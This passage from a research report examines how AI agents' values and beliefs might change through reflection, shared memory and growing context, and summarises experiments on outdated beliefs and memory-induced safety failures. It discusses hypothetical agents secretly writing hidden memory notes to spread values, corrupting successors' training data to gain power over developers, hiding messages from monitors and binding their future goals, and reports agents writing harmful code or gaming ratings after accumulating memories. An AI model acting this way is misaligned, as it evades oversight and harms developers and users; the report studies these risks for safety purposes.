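- Its basic picture of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness does not exist might keep its old concern, move it to something else, or conclude that nothing has value.

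An agent with memory can save its conclusions, and other instances that share the memory will read them too.

### Would an agent question its goals?

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (September 2025), Herd argues that long tasks naturally lead an agent to ask questions about its goals. An agent that sorts product reviews has to remember that it is doing so to evaluate a product, and that it is evaluating the product because a user asked. Nothing clearly stops it from then asking why it does what users ask. Herd concedes that an agent gains nothing by questioning a goal if the only possible result is to drop it. But an agent can also fail by misunderstanding its goal, and any goal held in a network's weights is somewhat imprecise, so it makes sense for the agent to try to clarify it.

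An early test gave this idea some support. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily models stepped back from what they were doing to reconsider their priorities, and how unstable their preferences were. Both increased with scale and capability among the models of that time. Herd points out that the test covered moves from a subgoal to its parent goal, but did not examine what happens when a model reasons about its highest goals.

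One commenter on Herd's essay replies that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask whether they want to get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop getting thirsty. Developers have spent enormous amounts of computation on making models follow instructions, and the commenter doubts that a model could reason its way out of that. Herd's essay partly answers this objection by arguing that training penalizes a model for abandoning its task only until the model stops doing so. The habit of staying on task may therefore be only just strong enough for the situations that arose in training. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much stronger the habit is than those situations required.

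*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, covers a related disagreement about an AI that can carry out a six-month research project. One participant argues that such an AI must have learned, in thousands of settings, to notice what it lacks and go and get it, so it would probably also look for ways to take over extra computers. The other thinks research ability could come from many learned habits that work together within one domain. The same system could, for example, plan its chess moves by searching ahead but repeat jokes it had heard without considering their effect. If he is right, an agent could be extremely useful without ever applying its planning skills to its own purpose. He admits that he cannot refute one of his opponent's main points, that original research already takes an AI further from its training data than a search for more computers would.

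*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, part of the 2026 series, acknowledges both doubts: agents may reflect only on strategies, and alignment training may give them motives good enough to survive reflection largely intact.

Frozen weights also make an agent's values harder to change. Every session starts from the weights that evaluators tested, so the model has to be convinced again of any conclusion it saved. The agent may record fifty pages of reasoning as a single line in its notes, without the argument that made the conclusion convincing. A later session might dismiss that line, or it might treat anything in its own notes as settled, and only experiments can show which is more common.

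Memory could also stop values from changing. Herd suggests that an agent with several open-ended goals might realize that a later change of goals would put all of them at risk. It could then rank its goals and leave instructions that bind its future self. This is Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity, plus a method that doesn't require changing the agent's weights. In one long conversation with Herd, Claude Opus 4.1 brought up preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Herd had asked many leading questions, so the conversation shows only that a model can arrive at the idea. Herd once hoped that agents would stabilize the goals their developers gave them, but he now thinks an agent would probably first examine which of its goals really matter, and might settle on the wrong ones.

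### Spread through shared memory

The third route is the spread of values from one instance to another. Alex Mallen makes the main argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. Mallen uses "memetic spread" to mean that a disposition that is rare at first becomes common or stronger through long-term memory.

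In his example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually responds in some minor way, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it also writes a note, in a memory that people cannot read, to make later instances care more about AI welfare. These instances might eventually care enough to seek power over the developer, for example by secretly corrupting the training data of future models.

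Mallen argues that selection would favour long-term aims that require influence, and that many of these aims are dangerous. An instance with such an aim has a reason to influence what other instances value, because more instances would then work towards it. This makes the aim especially likely to be passed on. An instance that cares only about its current task has no such reason.

This assumes that at least one instance acquires a long-term aim, perhaps by one of the other two routes. It also assumes that the instances share a memory. If each notes file belongs to one user, the problem is confined to that user's sessions. Finally, later instances must adopt the aim when they read about it. They have the same weights as the first instance, which makes agreement more likely, but if the aim was rare among instances to begin with, most of them may ignore the note or report it.

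Notes can also spread without any agent intending it. A shortcut that saves an hour may end up in every notes file because it is useful, even if it skips a safety check. Mallen recognizes that values could spread unintentionally, but expects developers to notice and prevent this more easily than deliberate spread. His argument better supports a claim about which values agents would spread on purpose than one about which values would spread most.

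Whether a harmful note spreads also depends on how quickly people delete it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each memory store that contains the note passes it to an average of 0.2 other stores a week, and people find and delete half of the copies every week. A copy then lasts two weeks on average and produces 0.4 new ones, so the note dies out. If agents hide the note and people find and delete only 5% of copies a week, each copy lasts 20 weeks on average and produces four new ones, so the note spreads. An agent with an influence-seeking value has a reason to copy the note and to hide it, but each copy may still not produce more than one new one.

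In 2025 Mallen called the risk "currently speculative". A year later, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he called it the most plausible way for AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers in the near future, though "quite unlikely right now". A model that became hostile during training would have to hide this in most of its tests. If hostility instead spread during use, tests could miss the original disposition, because it might be too rare or appear only when an agent received an ambitious real-world task. Mallen thought the models of May 2026 were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning for this to be likely, but he expected those limits to fade. Observers have already documented personas that spread between chats with users' help.

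### Bounded and legible updates

All three routes are more dangerous if an agent's updates are unbounded and illegible. Updates can be more or less bounded and more or less legible, in any combination.

| | Legible | Illegible |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | A short text file of notes, with fixed weights. People can read and edit each note. | A small store of numerical codes, with fixed weights. People can erase it but cannot easily tell what it contains. |
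| **Unbounded** | A text memory that the agent can extend and rewrite without limit. People can read each entry but may not foresee the combined effect of thousands. | Continual changes to the weights. People can test the result but cannot read what changed. |

Developers can undo any update if they have kept an earlier copy of the agent. Legibility helps them decide when to do so and lets them remove a harmful lesson without losing the useful ones. It also lets a filter examine what the agent retained, which may differ greatly from what it saw. A bound limits how much can go wrong before anyone notices.

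One disadvantage of text is that if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can copy them and start new agents with the same personality, without stealing any weights. Mallen also warns that agents might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and that companies might abandon readable memory if another kind worked better. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests that early adoption of text could make such a switch less attractive, because developers would build tools that depend on it and would use the readable notes to find faults.

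### Possible benefits of memory

A readable memory would also give monitors something new to inspect. An agent's reasoning on a single task shows little of what it has learned over months, while its notes might reveal a plan or a mistaken belief before the agent acts on it. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests an agent's choice of what to remember could reveal its values better than its answers do, because that choice would be harder to fake. This advantage may shrink if the agent knows people read its notes.

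Corrections could also take effect faster. If an agent has drawn the wrong lesson from a job, a person can edit one line of its memory and change what the agent reads in every later session, without waiting for a new model.

The essay also predicts that memory would improve self-reports. Developers can train a model to confess to bad behaviour, but software often removes the model's reasoning after each answer and cuts off the start of long conversations. The model may then lack the information to explain what it did. A detailed record would help, as long as the agent is honest and the record is accurate. The web-shop agent's inaccurate notes, for example, would have led it to report sincerely that it had wiped dummy data.

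### How fast and how far

These arguments describe ways values could change but include no rates. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) comes closest to providing them. It examines the hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. In the paper's scenario, the modifications come from a long-term memory that keeps growing.

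Their argument for the hypothesis compares an aligned AI to a warm pot in a cold room. Both are in a very specific state, and random changes tend to lead away from it. They then raise the objection that an AI that is misaligned but passes every test is also in a very specific state, so random changes might lead away from that one too. Drift toward misalignment would require some asymmetry, such as many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. They know of no test for such an asymmetry.

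They also simulate a population of 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment is either detectable or undetectable. Developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones whose traits are drawn from the current population. This removes agents that drift into misalignment quickly, so after t steps the typical remaining agent takes about t steps to drift. Roughly 1/t of the agents then drift at each step, and the sum of 1/t grows like the logarithm of t. The population therefore loses about as much alignment between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 10 and 20.

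That first run began with many agents that hardly drifted. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer of them, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift slowed. They conclude that drift could be too slow to matter or very fast, depending on how easily developers can find stable agents. Based on mixed evidence, they think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents.

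Agents that share one set of frozen weights would differ only in their memories, instructions and tasks, so developers might have less variation to select from than in the simulation. Developers could also reset every agent by erasing its memory. Each simulated agent is either aligned or misaligned, so the simulation does not estimate how far values would move. It would not distinguish an agent that leaves idle helpers running from one that sabotages its successor's training.

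## Experiments on out-of-date beliefs

Beliefs are easier to test than values because an experimenter can look up the right answer. Researchers have measured how out of date models' beliefs are, whether models can tell that they are out of date, and how they respond to newer information. Many of a model's other beliefs depend on its belief about the date.

### Two measurements of the current year

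*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes to estimate roughly where a language model places the present. The stated year is the average answer to ten prompts that ask for the current year directly. The tense year is the year at which the model switches from the past tense to the present or future when it continues a sentence. For example, the next word after "In 1960 there" is probably "was", while after "In 2050 there" it is more likely to be "will".

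In 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, the tense year was on average within 0.85 years, or about ten months, of the end of the model's pretraining data. The stated year develops later. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, gave widely different years in response to the ten prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered all ten with 2023, the year its pretraining data ended. The two probes then agreed to within about a year.

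When the experimenters supplied a new date, the stated year matched it far more often than the tense year did. The experimenters fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of the context, that gave the year as 2023. Then they replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the new date for 94.6% of these 351 years. The tense year matched it for only six (1.7%) and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Without this fine-tuning, the stated year matched for 50.7% and the tense year for 1.4%.

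The team also tried to change the year by modifying the model's weights. They fine-tuned eight copies of the model on data with every number from 1000 to 9999 shifted by a constant, so that 2023 became 2041, for example. They separately tested weight editing, which alters a small part of the network to replace a chosen association. One edit targeted the stated year and another the tense year. The table gives results for five of the eight target years, with the stated year first in each cell and the tense year second.

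| Target year | Date in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tense year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
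| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning brought the stated year to within a year of every target but matched the tense year exactly in only one of eight cases. Each edit moved the year it aimed at and left the other nearly unchanged.

The network's internal calculations may explain this. In a larger OLMo2 model, the experimenters found that a single quantity, computed where the model processes the year in the sentence, controls the tense. When they swapped in the value from a sentence with a different year, the tense changed to match. They found no equivalent for the stated year, which depended on different parts of the network when the question was worded differently. The model therefore seems to have no single record of the date that all its behaviour depends on.

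The figure of 1.7% makes the practical problem look worse than it is. Most of the 351 target years are absurd, and an agent normally has to adjust by only a year or two. When the prompt gave 2029, the tense year was exactly right. Some larger models also did better. Prompting moved Qwen3.5-27B's stated year correctly every time and its tense year correctly for 53.3% of targets, although the tense-year figure for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B was 1.1%. The experiment also does not show that the tense year affects any choice that matters, such as whether to run a search. It shows that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour. In the earlier clock example, the agent had one set of expectations about the date, but a real model may not.

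Stating the date can still correct some outdated answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined questions about who holds a position, in cases where a model gave the older answer even though its weights contained the newer one. Putting the date before the question recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases, depending on the model.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a single training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests these dates with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably before the events happened. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on a given morning. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method looks for dates at which the average score drops.

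Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates. Its average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in the three periods. Its developer's stated cutoff, January 2025, marks the end of the second period but does not reflect the model's weaker knowledge of the two years before it.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
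|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs come from separate stages of training. That may be right, but at least a dozen of the models they tested, from nine companies, show a drop in February 2023. The shared date points to something the models have in common, such as a source of web text, or to a change in the difficulty of the questions.

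The measured date also depends on the subject. On the news questions, the last drop for Llama 3.3 70B came in September 2023. On the financial questions in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same model did no better than chance after the middle of 2021. To find out how stale a model is for a particular job, a developer would have to test it on facts from that job.

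Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for measuring it. The cutoff that gpt-oss-120b reported was two years earlier than the one found by the news test, yet the model declined only 32% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff. A stale belief may also go unnoticed because the question does not mention time. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. It answered from older, less protective American standards, without mentioning that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024 or that the model's information might be out of date.

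### What models know and what they say they know

The financial benchmark, FinDendro, tests whether a model can recognise the limits of its own knowledge. It contains 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In one question, the model chooses the right value from a short list. In another, each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. Qian and colleagues measured knowledge on 1,340 of these facts, leaving out the statistics and prices that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. They kept all the interest-rate decisions, most of which left rates unchanged, but scored them so that a model that always answered "unchanged" would get only a third of the marks. Chance accuracy on the 1,340 facts is about 27%.

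GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. When it said it did not know, it was still right 61% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B erred in the other direction and kept claiming to know for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

The multiple-choice format may partly explain why GPT-5 claims to know fewer answers than it gets right. A person might pick Intel's closing price from four options and still honestly deny knowing it. The gap is widest for share prices, where GPT-5 answered 59% of questions correctly but claimed to know the answer to 5%. The gap would still matter to anyone who used GPT-5's denials to judge what it had seen in training.

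Investors face this problem when they test a model's forecasts on past events, because a model that has memorized the outcome only appears to predict it. A common remedy is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. When Qian and colleagues did this with GPT-5, the share of answers claiming to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%.

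Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. They told each model to use only what was known before January 2023, then compared its forecasts for events before and after its training cutoff. A model that ignored its later knowledge would do about equally well on both. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between them. Harder questions in the later set could have produced some of the remaining gap, so the team also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had an average squared error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, had 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

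Almost all of the models' written reasoning avoided mentioning later events, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the models were following the instruction. Models trained especially for reasoning wrote the cleanest explanations but had the largest remaining gap.

The wording and position of a date instruction also affect how well models follow it. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models used fewer facts from after the date when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that both instructions worked better before the question than after it. An agent that understood the limit and checked each fact against it would be less sensitive to phrasing. Training can partly teach this checking. When the team fine-tuned two small models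 to criticise answers that broke a date limit, the share of answers with later facts fell by 42 and 38 percentage points.

A deployed agent needs to move the date it assumes forward, rather than back as in these experiments. This is harder in one respect, because the agent's weights don't contain the newer facts, so it has to get them from another source.

### When retrieved text contradicts training

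Early experiments on conflicts between a model's trained knowledge and the text it is given produced very different results. In a 2021 experiment, models kept their trained answer 47% of the time, while in a 2024 experiment they followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The 2021 experiment inserted a different name into an existing passage, whereas the 2024 experiment used fluent passages written to support the new answer. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models drew on trained knowledge even when told to rely on the text, and on the text even when told to rely on what they knew.

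Models now almost always follow an up-to-date document about real facts. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the withdrawal of a standard treatment for people who have had a heart attack. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

Models that have to find the document themselves do slightly worse. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training cutoffs. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, answered 23% of the open questions correctly. With search, Luna and six open-weight configurations scored between 86% and 95%. The remaining errors often came from relying on search snippets, the few lines shown under each result. Answers were stale 6.4% of the time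 when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. In one case, the prompt gave Luna the current date, but it ran a single search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after somebody else had taken over.

Some models may read only snippets when a question looks easy, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that reading more would help. In a more convincing test, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page among search results, but none when the experimenters put the same page directly in its context. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 8 of 49.

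To study the failures that persist despite even this, Walters and colleagues tracked the competing answers through the network's layers. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new football club ranked above the old one partway through the network but below it in the final layers. The prompts also contained a note stating the old club, so both the context and the training supported the old answer.

A model can also abandon a correct belief when it reads outdated information. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and gave it one genuine but outdated document. A Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. Instructing the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Stronger models were also affected. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right after being given one outdated document.

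In these trials the model saw only the old document, whereas a real search often returns the current one as well. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested such mixtures with 144 difficult questions. Given only the correct evidence, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of them correctly. Adding outdated documents lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. Adding pages that answered a slightly different question, such as a national record in place of a world record, increased the drop to 15.3 points. False and misleadingly redated documents increased it to 27.8 points, or 36.8 if the experimenters also hid the sources' web addresses. Old text is much less harmful when the current text is beside it, though the risk remains. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) put old and new versions of a fact in an agent's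 memory. Whenever the old version caused the agent to change a correct answer, the agent gave the outdated value instead. That test used invented updates that contradicted familiar facts, so trained knowledge may have made the agent more likely to choose the old version.

Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document at two evaluation dates, one when its advice was still valid and one after it had been replaced. Dates alone changed the answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. The models could compare two dates but did not infer from them that the advice had expired. Ranking newer documents higher reduced overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10 points, and only when the dates were accurate. People who maintain a library or memory store would do better to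 mark each superseded document as expired.

Retrieval therefore corrects most out-of-date answers when the question names the fact and a current page is easy to find. It helps less when the model has to work out the answer from several sources. On the questions that Hu and colleagues collected, search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. For both models, the largest group of remaining errors came after retrieval, usually because conflicting pages misled the model when it already had the evidence it needed.

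### Facts that nobody asks about

Searching can correct an out-of-date belief only if the agent checks that belief. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the training cutoffs of the eight models it used. One direct question is whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive. An indirect one is a request for veteran British computer scientists who have criticised early programming languages and could write a foreword to a new book. Hoare, who died in March, would otherwise have been an obvious choice.

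At high reasoning effort, nearly all the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. With each company's own search tool, the median drop in accuracy on the indirect questions was 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. The drops were smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 and 18.7 points respectively, perhaps because models predict that officeholders will change.

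In most of the failures on questions about deaths, the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches for 23% of the indirect questions about deaths, even at high effort and with a prompt that gave it the date, its training cutoff and an instruction to search before answering anything time-sensitive. When it ran two or more searches, it did about as well as the other models. GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5% to 94.5% with more effort in the same test, so the weakness depends at least partly on how much an agent checks.

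Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model, without search, had recommended the person three times out of three. That makes the test a fair measure of whether an agent notices a change, but everyday use would include far fewer requests of this kind, so the drops can't be used to estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

The gap probably exists because a language model learns many separate patterns from different kinds of text, rather than storing each fact once and looking it up whenever it is relevant. One pattern connects Hoare's name to questions about his life, and another connects it to early programming languages. A sentence in the context reporting his death will easily correct the first pattern, but it will correct the second only if the model connects being dead with being unable to write a foreword. The experiment on the current year showed the same kind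 of separation in a simpler case.

Some consequences are too remote for an agent to discover by checking its answer. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a person who asks where to go on safari. An agent might confirm that a reserve is open and recommend it, unaware that a drought has driven the animals elsewhere. It is easy to infer poor sightings from the drought, but an agent that starts from the safari would have to think of everything that could spoil it. Phukan and colleagues argue that updating the weights would help here, because a model that had learned of the drought would at least know what to check.

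The effect of an update depends on how it is done. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that editing the weights changed one measure of the year without the other, and that fine-tuning on shifted dates rarely changed the tense year as well. A second stage of pretraining, on newer text of many kinds, did move OLMo2-1B's tense year, from 2021 to 2023. Broad training on later text may therefore have wider effects than an update aimed at a single fact, though it takes much more compute.

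### From short questions to long runs

Nearly all of these tests grade a single answer to a single question. An agent on a long job relies on many facts that nobody has listed for it. Suppose it needs 20 facts that have changed since its training cutoff and has a 5% chance of using the stale version of each. If the errors are independent, it will use at least one stale fact in 64% of runs. In practice, errors probably cluster, since an agent that forgets to check one fact about a software library may forget to check the others. Fewer runs would then contain errors, but each of those runs would contain more of them.

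Short tests also can't show what happens after a mistake. An agent that uses a command from an old version of a library will often see an error message and correct itself. An agent that applies an old limit for lead exposure will see nothing wrong, and may write a safety plan, a training leaflet and a purchase order based on it. A question-and-answer test would make the first agent look worse than it is in use and the second look better than it is.

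The test format can also make models less likely to accept false claims. Walters and colleagues usually required models to answer on a fixed last line, where one option was to say that they could not verify the claim. In a separate check, this line lowered Luna's rate of accepting false claims by 17.5 points. An agent in the middle of a task is not given such a line to fill in.

Finally, each test prompt gives the date close to the question. In a run that lasts for weeks, the date at the top of the context becomes outdated, and compaction may remove it. Even short searches push the original request further back. Walters and colleagues asked a model to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. When they repeated the full prompt after every page the model opened, it succeeded on 41 of 157 attempts that had previously failed. A model may also read the right date and reject it, as some have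 done when they mistook the real present for a test. Or its beliefs may change gradually as its context fills, which one question would not detect.

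## Experiments on agents whose context or memory grows

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a growing context changes a frozen model's answers. They asked six models questions, gave them something else to do, and asked again. Their use of "belief" includes moral and political opinions, which are closer to what this report calls values.

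### Talking and reading

In the talking conditions, two models discussed a question for up to ten rounds. In a debate, each model took a side and could argue for it in any way. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's position with a single technique, such as supplying information or appealing to empathy. Half of the 60 questions were moral dilemmas, and the rest were requests that one of the two models would answer and the other would refuse as unsafe.

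In the reading conditions, the model either read up to 80,000 words connected with a political or historical figure or researched the figure on the web and wrote a report, and nobody argued with it. Before and after, it took a position on 51 survey statements about subjects such as gun control and abortion.

The experimenters also tested whether actions followed stated opinions. They gave the model a task and a set of tools, and choosing a tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. Another model classified the position each choice expressed. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that changed, then the percentage of actions. The persuasion figures are for persuasion by supplying information.

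| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
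| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Geng and colleagues' detailed results show a looser connection between stated opinions and actions than their summary, which concludes that actions changed in line with opinions. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed far more of its statements than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. Stated opinions changed mostly in the first few rounds, whereas actions kept changing as the conversation grew. A tester who only asked a model for its opinion could therefore miss a change in its actions. Even where similar percentages of statements and actions changed, the changes may have occurred on different questions.

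The 54.7% for GPT-5 does not mean that it lost half its values. The experimenters chose unsafe requests on which the models disagreed, so many of the answers were open to argument. Claude often refused these requests and argued that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards caution. A model forced to choose between two options can also change its answer by chance. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its survey answers after reading, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

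The remaining shift was generally towards the politics of the text, which chance would not explain. To find out which parts of a text mattered, the team masked up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. For DeepSeek-V3.1, masking 200 sentences lowered the rate for conservative texts from 16.7% to 6.7%, but raised it for progressive texts from 10.0% to 27.8%. Geng and colleagues infer that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific facts. They could be right, but the test used only three texts of each kind and ten questions, and a long book makes the same point in many places, so the masking may have missed some relevant passages.

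The second question came immediately after the talking or reading, so the experiment does not show how long the changes last.

### Memory that builds up over unrelated tasks

Over months of use, an agent with memory may make mistakes more often for reasons unrelated to its memory. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An email assistant with memory committed privacy and other violations more often as it worked through the emails in order. An assistant without memory did too, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

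To isolate the effect of memory, the team saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the agent on the same 40 harmless requests with each copy. The agent could read the memory during these tests but not add to it. The same model also answered every request without memory. The team counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory.

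They ran this test on eight memory designs in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. Violation rates generally rose as memory grew. Designs that searched broadly across the whole history reached about 30% to 50%, while one that kept mostly recent items usually stayed between 10% and 20%. Designs that retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original wording. The team picked requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure leaves out any violations that memory prevented.

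In a typical failure, an assistant at the medical practice stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and family history. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication, the search finds the first patient's notes, and the assistant includes those details in its reply. Shuffling the interactions left the upward trend largely in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

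Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep their notes in plain files. Each of 20 tests included a note from the agent's earlier work describing a routine that would expose passwords or other credentials. The team then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated conversations with developers. As this material grew, the agents exposed credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on the OpenClaw platform and 30% on SecLaw.

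The team built a monitor that examines each request and the retrieved memories before the office assistant answers. It caught 97% of the memory-induced violations at the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office. Judging from its overall scores, roughly half of its warnings at the practice and three in five at the registrar's office were false alarms. That might be acceptable if a warning only made the agent answer without memory, but it would be a nuisance if a person had to check each one.

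### Lessons from an agent's own successes

Memory can also hold lessons about what worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice on a standard set of software problems, and the agent wrote down general strategies from its attempts. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, and nobody tried to corrupt it. The team then asked it to write harmful code, with and without these strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6% when the strategies were included.

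In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, creating 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the ratings they had received. In one medical case, reassurance had been rated well in the past, and the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to somebody who had been shot. Several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories. The team designed the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the result shows that models can follow such a shortcut, but not how often one would arise.

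A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations shows one way an agent could become less safe as its memory grows. The agent's behaviour on ten test requests was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. In the office experiments, risk grew with the volume of stored material, but here a single rewarded mistake caused the drop in safety.

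Shao and colleagues tried telling the agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the unsafe share in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both agents were still much less safe than without memory.

Users' ratings may systematically favour the wrong behaviour. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemEvoBench* with nine models on 108 advice questions and 83 tasks involving tools. Each agent's memory initially mixed sound entries with misleading ones, such as a report that coffee had cured a headache. Misleading entries can come from ordinary mistakes or from someone planting them deliberately. The agent then handled three related requests, and software added each answer to its memory. In half the runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained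 about cautious answers.

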